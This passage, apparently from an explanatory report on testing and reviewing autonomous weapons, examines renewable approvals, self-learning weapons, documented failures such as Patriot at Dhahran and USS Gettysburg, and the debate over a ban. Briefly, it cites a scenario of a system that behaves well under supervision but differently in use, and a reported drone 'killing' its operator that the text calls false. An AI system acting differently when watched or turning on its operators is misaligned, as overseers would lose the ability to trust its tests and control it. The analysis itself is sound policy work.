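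Nobody would receive the report from this munition, however, because it has no radio and its explosion destroys its memory, whether it hits the target or empty ground. Engineers could add a transmitter that sends a picture and a score just before impact, though the enemy may jam it or use the signal to find the munition. A second drone could film the attack, but it would show only what the munition hit, not what it nearly hit. Both methods would take away some capability, because a transmitter adds weight and uses battery power, and a drone that films attacks is unavailable for other tasks.

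Richard and colleagues suggest that approval should have to be renewed. Officials would set conditions under which the evidence expires and name someone responsible for acting when they are met. The munition's approval might lapse after 60 days, after any change to the classifier, or when troops report a new kind of decoy. Stocks could then be unusable in the week an offensive begins, and a commander would press hard for an extension. But the commander would at least have to ask for one, rather than unknowingly relying on old results.

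### Can reviews keep up with updates?

Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Winning by the Rules* that cutting rules to speed up approvals cannot remove the main difficulty, which is that testing a learned system can take longer than building its next version. A small change in the training data may alter the system's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. If reviewers start work only when the weapon is ready to field, they fall behind, and any defect they find may force developers to redo every later version built on the faulty one.

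One proposal is for the United States and other NATO countries to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that the review runs alongside development. Companies could decide when to consult them. In the first month, when adding another source of information was still cheap, an adviser might have asked how the munition would recognise a captured launcher under tow.

This would probably prevent some wasted work without limiting the munition's range or targets. It would not reduce the number of flights below 299, or reveal a decoy the enemy has not yet invented. Wood and Hamilton intend the advisers to help companies without adding oversight, so a company in a hurry could ignore them. Someone independent would still have to judge the result, because an adviser who helped shape a design may be slow to find fault with it.

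### Weapons that learn in use

The munition's classifier stays fixed between updates, but some future weapons may continue to learn during operations. This could be valuable against an enemy that changes its paint every month, but it also makes test results "only a snapshot" of the weapon, in the words of the Department of Defense. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change until the vehicle refused to cross a ploughed field. Learning can also overwrite earlier training, especially about rare but important situations, so a drone that spends three months over desert may lose the ability to identify a school bus.

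If each drone learns separately, the drones will share fewer failures, but a test of one will not fully apply to the others. If they pool what they learn, an error learned by one will spread to all of them.

Many lawyers think a weapon that learns will need repeated Article 36 reviews after fielding, as well as one before. The International Committee of the Red Cross already treats a weapon as new if a modification alters its function, and a change the software makes to itself could count too. The objection is that a review is supposed to come before use. If lawyers examine a drone each month, it may have spent three weeks attacking in a way nobody has approved by the time they find the change.

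One answer is that each review must cover what the weapon does now and everything it could plausibly learn before the next review, which is feasible only if engineers restrict the learning. On this view, a weapon could learn to aim further ahead of a moving vehicle without a new review, because it would be attacking the same target more efficiently with no added legal risk. It would not be allowed to learn to attack closer to civilians, however much that improved its success rate. Reviewers would also need access to the weapons during a war, possibly to each one individually.

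Such a restriction is harder to write for a classifier. A rule that the threshold may never fall below 0.95 would not be enough, because learning changes the scores, and a bus that used to score 0.4 might now score 0.97. Engineers could instead freeze the classifier that lawyers and testers examined, and add a second one that keeps learning but can only cancel attacks. The drone would then attack only objects that the frozen classifier had also passed. It could learn to leave pipe lorries alone, but it could never learn to recognise a launcher in new paint, which is the main thing an army would want it to learn.

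## Failures in fielded weapons that testing had missed

Several automated weapons have failed after armed forces had tested and fielded them, and official inquiries explain in detail how a few of those failures happened. The two best-documented cases involve Patriot, an American air-defence system. Its radar and computer track incoming aircraft and missiles and guide interceptor missiles towards them. Its crew can work manually or leave most of an engagement to the computer, which follows rules that programmers wrote rather than using a trained classifier like the munition's.

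### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

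When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where a Scud should appear next. It then searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. It confirmed an object inside the gate as a Scud and ignored anything outside it.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Each tick therefore came out about 0.0000000954 seconds short. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the error was

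3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

The gate shifted by this error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, which gives a shift of 687 metres.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

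After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the Patriot's range gate, the area where its radar looked for a target, had shifted so far that the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The error would have done little harm in the war Patriot's designers planned for. They built the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour, and expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours, the gate would have shifted by about nine metres for a target at that speed. The battery at Dhahran had run 25 times as long and faced a target three times as fast, so its gate shifted about 75 times as far.

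Better testing would almost certainly have caught this failure. Testers could have left a battery switched on for a day and fed it a simulated Scud, and the Army did run an endurance test after the war. But testers would first have had to list running time among the conditions that mattered. In a similar failure in 2007, the computers on six F-22 fighters crashed as the planes crossed the international date line, a condition that would have been inexpensive to simulate. The pilots lost navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications but got home. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, suggests that some part of the code could not handle the jump in time.

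The Army also had two weeks' warning before the failure at Dhahran. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data reached the American project office on February 11. The data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. The shift grew steadily, so after about 20 hours it would reach 50 per cent, the point at which the system lost its target. Officials did not make that calculation, because they assumed that nobody else ran a Patriot for even eight hours at a time.

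They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting a battery took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, so telling crews to restart every few hours would have been enough. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

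During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In March a battery misidentified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. In April the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that looked like an enemy one.

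A Patriot crew is supposed to recognise friendly aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio query, and a device on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. The board said the version then in use "performed very poorly". The Register (2004) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's IFF. The ministry also found that the American crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on its technology and lacked equipment that could have helped it identify the jet.

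The board found two further weaknesses. Batteries received little information from other radars and aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone". The system also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to study each object, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

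These figures make the 2003 case unusually informative, because inquiries seldom report how often a weapon could have failed but did not. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units. If each unit had detected every flight, the total would have been about 2.5 million sightings of friendly aircraft. The true number was lower because no unit could cover the whole region, but the board also puts the possible sightings in the millions.

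| What the two wrong attacks are compared with | Number | Rate of wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft | about 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Targets the batteries fired at | 11 | 2 in 11 |

The same two mistakes can make Patriot look extremely reliable, as in the top row, or alarming, as in the bottom row. A programme manager would probably cite the top row, and a pilot the bottom one. The rows differ so much because of the same base-rate problem as in the example of the munition over farmland.

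Live trials alone could hardly have measured an error this rare. By the rule of three, testers would need about 61,500 friendly flights without a wrong attack to rule out a rate of 1 in 20,500. That is 1.5 times as many flights as the coalition flew in the war. A simulator that filled a battery's screens with thousands of friendly aircraft might have produced the same confusion sooner, but this is uncertain because the board often had too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

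Testers and crews had already found the identification problem, however. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, according to the board, which "remains puzzled" why nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. More testing would have found the same fault again. The board wanted the Army to repair IFF, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and give operators more control over what a battery did.

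### A cruiser and its own jets, 2024

Identification failed again on December 22, 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on an American aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser fired a second missile at another jet, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

The captain of USS Gettysburg decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack. But the captain's team had labelled the first jet as an anti-ship missile launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's data links and its identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. A person who can stop an attack adds little protection if they see the same wrong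 label that the computer is using.

Navy officers said the IFF software fault affected ships "across the board". Since the incident, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system these ships use. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting around that time, so many ships had the fault before anyone traced it.

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser as causes. It does not mention the software. The software and the problems with training and the crew probably both contributed. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the investigators considered the incident entirely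 avoidable. Trials of the cruiser, the carrier and its jets together, against many simulated attackers, might have revealed the bad labels and the crew's poor preparation.

### The South African gun accident, 2007

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at a South African army training centre swung sideways and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The gun had a computer-controlled mode, and the press asked whether software had caused the deaths. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that both the military board of inquiry and the police ruled that out.

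The defence minister told parliament that the crews had set all eight guns to manual that day (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). In that mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in position. One gun jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew started firing again, it turned to the left and fired a burst at the guns beside it. The minister said it fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while Engelbrecht reports eight shells in two seconds.

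The inquiry found that a connection between the hand controls and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, adds that pins had sheared in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

Firing trials were a poor way to find this fault. Two days before the accident, another battery had done the same exercise with eight guns and fired 500 to 800 rounds from each, at least 4,000 in all, without trouble. Taking a few guns apart would have worked much better. If ten of the 48 guns already had sheared pins, inspectors would have had a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one by opening five guns at random, and a 93 per cent chance by opening ten. Some of the pins may have sheared later, which would lower those chances. Mechanical stops, which keep a gun from turning outside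 a set arc, would have limited the harm whatever the cause, but an outside engineer told Engelbrecht that they seemed to be missing.

The accident is very little help in understanding autonomous weapons, although it involved a gun with a computer. It was the kind of breakdown that engineers have long known how to measure, and it was deadly partly because one user's warning did not reach another.

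### Failures of uncrewed systems in trials

Many of the recent publicly known failures of uncrewed systems happened in trials. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans, who reported the collision for Reuters, also describes a test some weeks earlier in which a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers picked the captain up, and nobody reported a serious injury.

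A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents involved both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. In April, the responsible Navy office had publicly praised a successful demonstration of software that controlled some of these boats. After the July collision, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

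Drone boats remained in use after the trials. Novelly (2026) reports in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* that a boat from Saronic, one of the two makers involved in the collision, picked up the crew of a crashed helicopter. The rescue is encouraging, but one success is weak evidence that engineers have fixed the earlier faults.

An uncrewed fighter jet, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off in California on April 6, 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Engineers changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by May 21.

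Air Force colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response supported a policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". His argument is sound for this fault, since losing an empty prototype in a desert is far better than losing a fielded aircraft over a town. But faults that appear just after take-off are the easiest to find in trials, whereas no number of four-hour trials would have revealed the fault in the Patriot's clock.

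Wood argues more broadly for tolerating failures in trials. If every reported fault leads to demands that a project stop, companies will learn to hide faults. A company that knew about the F-22's problem could have kept the jets away from the date line during tests, and the Air Force would have discovered the problem in a war. This is a good reason not to count the drone-boat collision as evidence against fielding drone boats, but it does not justify fielding a weapon in which the developer keeps finding serious faults.

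### Failures of uncrewed systems in use

A weapon can still be in testing after it has been fielded. In November 2025, two Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests in Florida, one of them after falling 8,000 feet. Altius can carry weapons, and its maker, Anduril, had by then sent many to Ukraine. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* quotes the company calling such incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua relays a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian security forces had found Altius drones crashing and missing their targets. Anduril says the systems it sent have been effective.

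The failure of Anduril's Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter, is better explained. The company sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war, and Russian jamming often defeated them. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt the drones' flight plans. Testers could have jammed satellite navigation on a test range, though perhaps not in the way Russian units did. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and it delivered an updated model in December 2023.

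The most serious recent case, and the least certain, occurred on July 6, 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, describes the targeting system as experimental. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the drone's software had learned to recognise propane tanks and selected them as its target. The drone missed the tanks and hit a wall near where the victims were sheltering. Investigators found a small commercial computer in the wreckage but no antenna.

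Nobody outside Russia knows what tests the drone had passed, or whether the recognition software or the steering caused the miss. Its operators had sent it to that petrol station, so it was not lost or attacking at random. If it had hit the propane, it might have killed more people. If the system was experimental, the attack may itself have been a trial that put residents of Zaporizhzhia at risk.

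### What the incident record leaves out

In all the cases above that led to a published official inquiry, the people killed or endangered belonged to the armed forces using the weapon, or to an ally. Armed forces notice when one of their jets fails to return and have strong reasons to find out why, but they may never learn that one of their munitions mistakenly hit a farmer's lorry behind enemy lines. The public record therefore probably overrepresents friendly fire relative to attacks on civilians. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia became known because the country under attack examined the wreckage.

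Public lists of incidents do not solve this problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents and hazards. It includes the drone-boat accidents, under *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), but also a successful first flight, under *Anduril's YFQ-44A Autonomous Combat Drone Completes First Flight Test* (2025), so counting its entries would not give the number of failures. Some widely repeated stories are also false. In 2023 newspapers reported that a simulated American drone had "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission, but Wood notes that the Air Force never ran such a simulation.

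Most cases also lack a count of uses without incident. Reuters could not establish how many Altius flights had failed. If there were only two crashes, the rate would be 1 per cent over 200 flights and about 0.2 per cent over 900. Without such counts, nobody can use the cases to tell whether autonomous weapons make more mistakes than crewed ones, or whether they are improving.

Dhahran shows that an error too small to matter in a weapon's planned use can cause harm in war, and the 2003 attacks show that a system can work well against its intended targets and still kill friendly crews. Neither case shows how often a learned classifier would make such mistakes, because Patriot did not use one. The munition's classifier could be more or less reliable than Patriot's rules.

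Hindsight also makes the missing tests look easier to choose than they were. Running the system for 20 hours is an obvious test to anyone who has read about Dhahran, but before the war it was one of a great many conditions that testers could have tried, and most of the others would have revealed nothing.

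## Whether the limits of testing justify a full ban

Some campaigners and researchers conclude from the limits of testing that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons at all. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. No feasible programme of tests can put an acceptably low limit on the chance that an autonomous weapon will make grave unintended attacks in war.
2. Armed forces may use a weapon only if somebody has put such a limit on that chance.
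3. Therefore, armed forces may not use autonomous weapons.

A grave attack might be a strike on a crowded bus, or 50 munitions diving at farm lorries in one morning. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it applies only to use, and it no longer holds if testers later find a way to set the limit. Human Rights Watch (2012) went further, calling for a treaty to "absolutely prohibit" the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. A ban on development would also stop most of the work that might make the weapons testable, so its supporters need to show that this work would fail or is too dangerous to try.

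Human Rights Watch no longer asks for a full ban. Its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* proposes to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, as does Stop Killer Robots, the campaign of about 270 organisations that it helped to found. But doubts about testing also support these narrower proposals, so it still matters how much those doubts can justify.

### Why tests may never set a limit

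In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue on technical grounds that the draft text then before the United Nations relied too heavily on testing. They say this is because testers cannot predict how a system will behave when nobody understands its inner workings, and because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure".

Some of the other risks Colijn and Podar describe would be harder to test for. In one scenario, a system ordered to reduce the sound of gunfire learns to attack building sites and fireworks. In another, a system behaves well under supervision but differently in use, so no number of successful trial flights would show that it was safe. However, these scenarios are invented, and they involve software that pursues goals or keeps learning. The hypothetical munition has a fixed classifier and a rule based on scores and time,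 so it cannot detect that it is on a test range. Colijn and Podar end by calling for a global consensus and adaptive oversight, and do not explicitly ask for a ban.

Self-driving cars provide actual data. Cummings sorted the crashes of such cars in California in 2023 into four kinds.

| Kind of crash | Share of crashes | Had designers anticipated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes, possibly for an obstacle that isn't there | 50% | No |
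| Car handles another road user's unexpected action badly | 33% | No |
| Car misses a real obstacle | 10% | Yes |
| Car sees correctly but plans badly | 7% | Yes |

About five in six crashes were therefore of kinds that emerged only after companies had put the cars on public roads. This is good evidence that developers overlook whole categories of failure, but it does not show that the failures were frequent, because the figures are shares of crashes rather than crashes per mile.

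*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that better testing can make accidents in complex systems less likely but never rule them out, and that over a long enough time they are inevitable. That is true of anything with a failure rate above zero. If a weapon makes one grave error in a million missions and an army flies 10,000 missions a year, the army should expect one such error a century. The argument for a ban needs the stronger claim that nobody can show the rate is that low. This claim is well supported for a munition that an army uses widely, updates often and sends against an enemy who studies it. Even 300 flights without a failure leave an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate, and only for the conditions that testers sampled.

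The premise about when armies may use force is harder to state precisely. Human Rights Watch objects that the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires only "sufficient confidence" that weapons are robust, whereas the 2012 version referred to measures to "ensure" it. But no test can ensure that a weapon will never attack the wrong people, so a rule requiring certainty would forbid every weapon. A rule requiring an "acceptably low" chance of such an attack needs a figure, and neither the Pentagon nor the supporters of a ban have supplied one.

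### Soldiers and shells are not fully tested either

One objection to a ban is that armies would have to give up much of what they already have if they could use only what tests had shown to be safe enough. An infantry recruit might make no mistakes in 60 exercises in which the right choice is sometimes to hold fire. By the rule of three, the chance of a wrong shot could still be as high as 5 per cent, yet nobody concludes that infantry should be barred from fighting. Regan and Davidovic, in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, point out that testers can also try conventional weapons in only a fraction of the settings where soldiers may use them.

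Supporters of a ban can reply that other soldiers usually don't repeat one soldier's mistakes. Scharre describes an autonomous weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type do the same elsewhere. The damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long it takes a person to notice and step in. If an army launches 50 munitions together, all may have dived at their targets before the first report arrives.

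People can share errors too. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military office and several later checks missed the error. Ordinary guided missiles can also all carry the same software fault. The important question is how many attacks take place before somebody discovers the error. An army that launched five munitions and checked what they had hit before launching more would make at most five wrong attacks before it could stop, even if the failure rate stayed the same.

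Armies trust soldiers partly because officers have experience with people, and they trust shells partly because engineers understand the physics. Beyond test results, they have no comparable reason to trust a classifier.

The objection therefore defeats the premise as stated, but supporters of a ban could narrow it. They could demand a tested limit only for weapons that nobody has other good reasons to trust and that can repeat a mistake many times before anyone intervenes. This narrower rule would still forbid an army from launching dozens of the munitions at once over farmland. It would not clearly forbid launching them one at a time and checking each result, so it would not support a full ban.

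### Doing better than people

Another objection is that the weapon only has to do less harm than the soldiers it replaces. Regan and Davidovic want testers to compare an AI-enabled weapon with the available alternatives, including a person doing the same task. This seems more sensible than a fixed limit, because a commander who gives up one weapon will often use another.

The difficulty lies in measuring the difference. If crews attack the wrong vehicle at a rate p₁ and munitions at a rate p₂, the number of missions that each would have to fly is roughly

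n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If crews go wrong in 2 missions out of 100 and munitions in 1, each must fly about 2,300 missions to give testers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If both are ten times safer, with rates of 2 and 1 in 1,000, each must fly about 23,500. Showing which is safer therefore takes more missions as both become safer.

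Testers could avoid most of those flights by showing crews and the classifier the same recorded scenes. But a crew in a quiet room is not tired or frightened. Recordings also cannot show how people would react to the weapon. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a person who faces a police robot instead of an officer, shows fear or anxiety, and so looks threatening to the machine. Recordings of people facing officers would not contain that reaction.

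Evidence from other fields may not apply to autonomous weapons either. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but Cummings rejects the claim that AI drives better than people, because every driverless-car company relies on remote staff to help its cars. The crash figures therefore measure the combined performance of software and people, and a munition with no radio link can't get human help.

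Comparing the mistakes of soldiers and weapons also leaves out deliberate crimes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban was premature. Scharre, who cites Arkin, notes that soldiers commit deliberate atrocities as well as errors. The munition will never attack a village to avenge a dead friend, but it will also never refuse an order. If a commander draws its search area around a refugee convoy, it will search the convoy for launchers. Trials of recognition accuracy do not measure either effect.

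A weapon with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it is used more often. Suppose an army flies 1,000 crewed missions a year and attacks the wrong vehicle on 2 per cent of them, which makes 20 wrong attacks. If it then buys cheap autonomous munitions that go wrong half as often, and launches 5,000 a year, it makes 50 wrong attacks. The comparison with soldiers is fair only if testers also ask how many of the extra attacks would have happened without the new weapon.

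### Uses narrow enough to test

Some uses are so restricted that testers can put a limit on the danger. Scharre judged in 2016 that armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles or under the sea, where no civilians were present, if they limited the time and area tightly enough. According to Wood, critics object to weapons that might act unpredictably or fail to tell soldiers from civilians, but not usually to established weapons such as the Phalanx gun.

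In an empty area, a navy can put an upper limit on the risk to civilians by observing the area, without testing the weapon's classifier. Suppose a version of the munition hunts warships in a closed patch of sea for 40 minutes at a time. Before using it, the navy watches that patch for 6,000 periods of 40 minutes, or about 167 days, and sees no civilian vessel. By the rule of three, a civilian vessel should be there in no more than 1 period in 2,000. Even if the classifier labeled every vessel a target, the munition would then hit a civilian vessel on at most 1 mission in 2,000, provided that it stayed inside the area.

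The calculation assumes that the periods are independent and that war does not change the traffic. These assumptions may not hold, since fishing boats tend to arrive in groups and refugees may take to the sea once fighting starts. But a navy can keep watching the traffic, which is much easier than predicting how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar scene. For uses like this one, the claim that no feasible test can limit the danger is probably false.

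Campaigners reply that weapons approved for narrow uses rarely stay limited to them. Human Rights Watch cites the criticism that early American drones escaped proper review because they entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft and were armed later. The Pentagon's directive permits exports, after which the United States no longer has sole control of the weapon. A developer who has tested a munition over empty sea cannot stop a foreign buyer from launching it over a harbour. The directive also does not bind the CIA or the police.

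Militaries can take care when they put a weapon to wider use. In 2005 the US Army mounted the Phalanx, a gun built to defend ships, on trailers to shoot down rockets and mortar shells over Baghdad. The Army used rounds that self-destruct in the air so that they would not fall on people in the city.

The campaigners' reply that use would widen supports a full ban only if lesser restrictions would fail and a ban would hold. If officials can restrict a weapon through software locks, export conditions or a treaty, the risk of wider use is a reason to impose those restrictions. A ban has one practical advantage, which is that an inspector who finds a forbidden weapon does not have to establish where its owner meant to use it. But the same drone may be autonomous or not depending on its software, so inspectors would still find it difficult to tell whether it was forbidden.

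### Lives that a ban might cost

A ban could lead to more deaths if the banned weapons would have been more accurate than the ones armies used instead. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made this case in its final report. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* says that misidentified targets are the leading cause of inadvertent attacks in combat, so better recognition software could reduce civilian casualties. The prediction is reasonable, but it depends on the software recognising targets better than people do in war, which is disputed.

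Banning a munition that errs less often than human crews would lead to more wrong attacks, and so would allowing one that errs more often. Suppose crews make a wrong attack in 2 per cent of missions, and the munition's true rate in war is either 1 per cent or 5 per cent, but nobody knows which. Over 10,000 missions, the crews would make 200 wrong attacks, and the munition would make either 100 or 500.

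| | Munition's rate is 1% | Munition's rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks if the army uses munitions | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong attacks if it keeps using crews | 200 | 200 |
| Effect of a ban | 100 more wrong attacks | 300 fewer wrong attacks |

If q is the probability that the munition is the more accurate kind, a ban reduces the expected number of wrong attacks when 300 × (1 − q) is greater than 100 × q, which means when q is below 75 per cent. An official who is only 60 per cent sure that the munition is better than the crews should therefore keep it out of service. This result depends on the invented figures and ignores the lives of the pilots whom the munition would replace. Even so, when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, believing that the munition is probably more accurate isn't enough to justify using it.

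Because the evidence is so thin, it matters a great deal who has to produce it. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, addressed this in a 2019 comment on the right to life. Human Rights Watch reports that the committee recommended that states not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless it is established that their use conforms with that right. On this view, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the weapon. The committee's comments influence courts and governments but, unlike the treaty, do not bind states.

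There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the army, which chooses to launch the munition and holds the test data. The farmers underneath have no say in the launch and don't see the data. Regulators similarly keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it works and is acceptably safe, even though some patients may die while they wait.

Opponents of a ban can answer that keeping the old weapons is also a choice, and that civilians die from unguided shells whose makers never had to meet such a standard. This is a strong reason to test the old weapons too, but it does not establish that autonomous weapons are better. Because a developer can in principle meet a burden of proof, the committee's "unless" supports keeping autonomous weapons out of use until somebody has shown enough, rather than banning them permanently. The committee does not specify how much evidence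 would be enough.

### Rigorous testing instead of a ban

Regan and Davidovic accept much of the case against relying on tests, but not the conclusion that autonomous weapons should be banned outright. They call the range of scenarios that testers would have to cover "immense, if not infinite", and expect the failures of AI-enabled weapons to be harder to predict than those of conventional ones. But they think a state may develop such weapons to protect its people. They draw on the just war tradition, a body of ethical thought about when and how states may fight, to derive two duties for a state that prepares for war with these weapons. It must test them rigorously and review their legality before deploying them, and it must avoid alarming its rivals into deploying their own without proper tests.

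They would accept some failures, as long as the weapon fails in ways that do little harm, instead of demanding a precise limit on risk. They also favour fielding a weapon gradually. With the figures above, an army could begin with 200 missions. A munition with a 1 per cent error rate would make about two wrong attacks and one with a 5 per cent rate about ten, while crews would make about four. At worst, the army would probably learn which kind of munition it had after about six more wrong attacks than crews would have made, instead of 300 more. This works only if the army finds out what each munition hit. People living in the area would also become subjects of an experiment they never agreed to.

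The duty not to alarm rivals also matters to the case for a ban, because states cannot see how capable one another's software is, and each may assume the worst and hurry. A ban that all the main military powers obeyed would remove much of this pressure, but the United States and Russia oppose even a binding treaty, and a state that did sign could not easily check whether others were cheating. Compliance with an agreement to test thoroughly would be hard to check for the same reason, which is grounds to doubt both remedies.

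Cummings also prefers strict testing to an outright ban, although a diagram in the same paper places AI-enabled weapons in the region of highest risk. Cummings's reason is that the AI in a weapon is the same AI that runs smart-home devices and plans routes for airliners. This is not a persuasive objection to banning its use in weapons, since states have banned chemical weapons while continuing to use chlorine to clean drinking water. Cummings argues more persuasively that when modern weapons act too fast for people to supervise each attack, people have to exercise control earlier, by certifying the weapon. This requires far better tests than armed forces now have.

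Testing can replace a ban only if someone has the power to reject a weapon. Wood thinks that faults found in development are mostly a reason to fix them, but accepts that agencies may have to scrap a weapon when they cannot remove or reduce a danger. The American record gives limited reassurance. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through the directive's senior review, which the department had created seven years earlier. The Pentagon has since cut the staff of its independent test office. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft rules that states agreed at the United Nations in September 2026 no longer mention predictability or reliability. Supporters of either approach therefore have to explain who would require the tests or obey the ban.

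### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A person can oppose autonomous weapons today on grounds of reliability without wanting to ban them. Anthropic took this position in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over its Claude models, which the Pentagon already used for intelligence analysis and planning. Anthropic wanted its contracts to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use.

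In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. The offer suggests that he does not rule out such weapons permanently.

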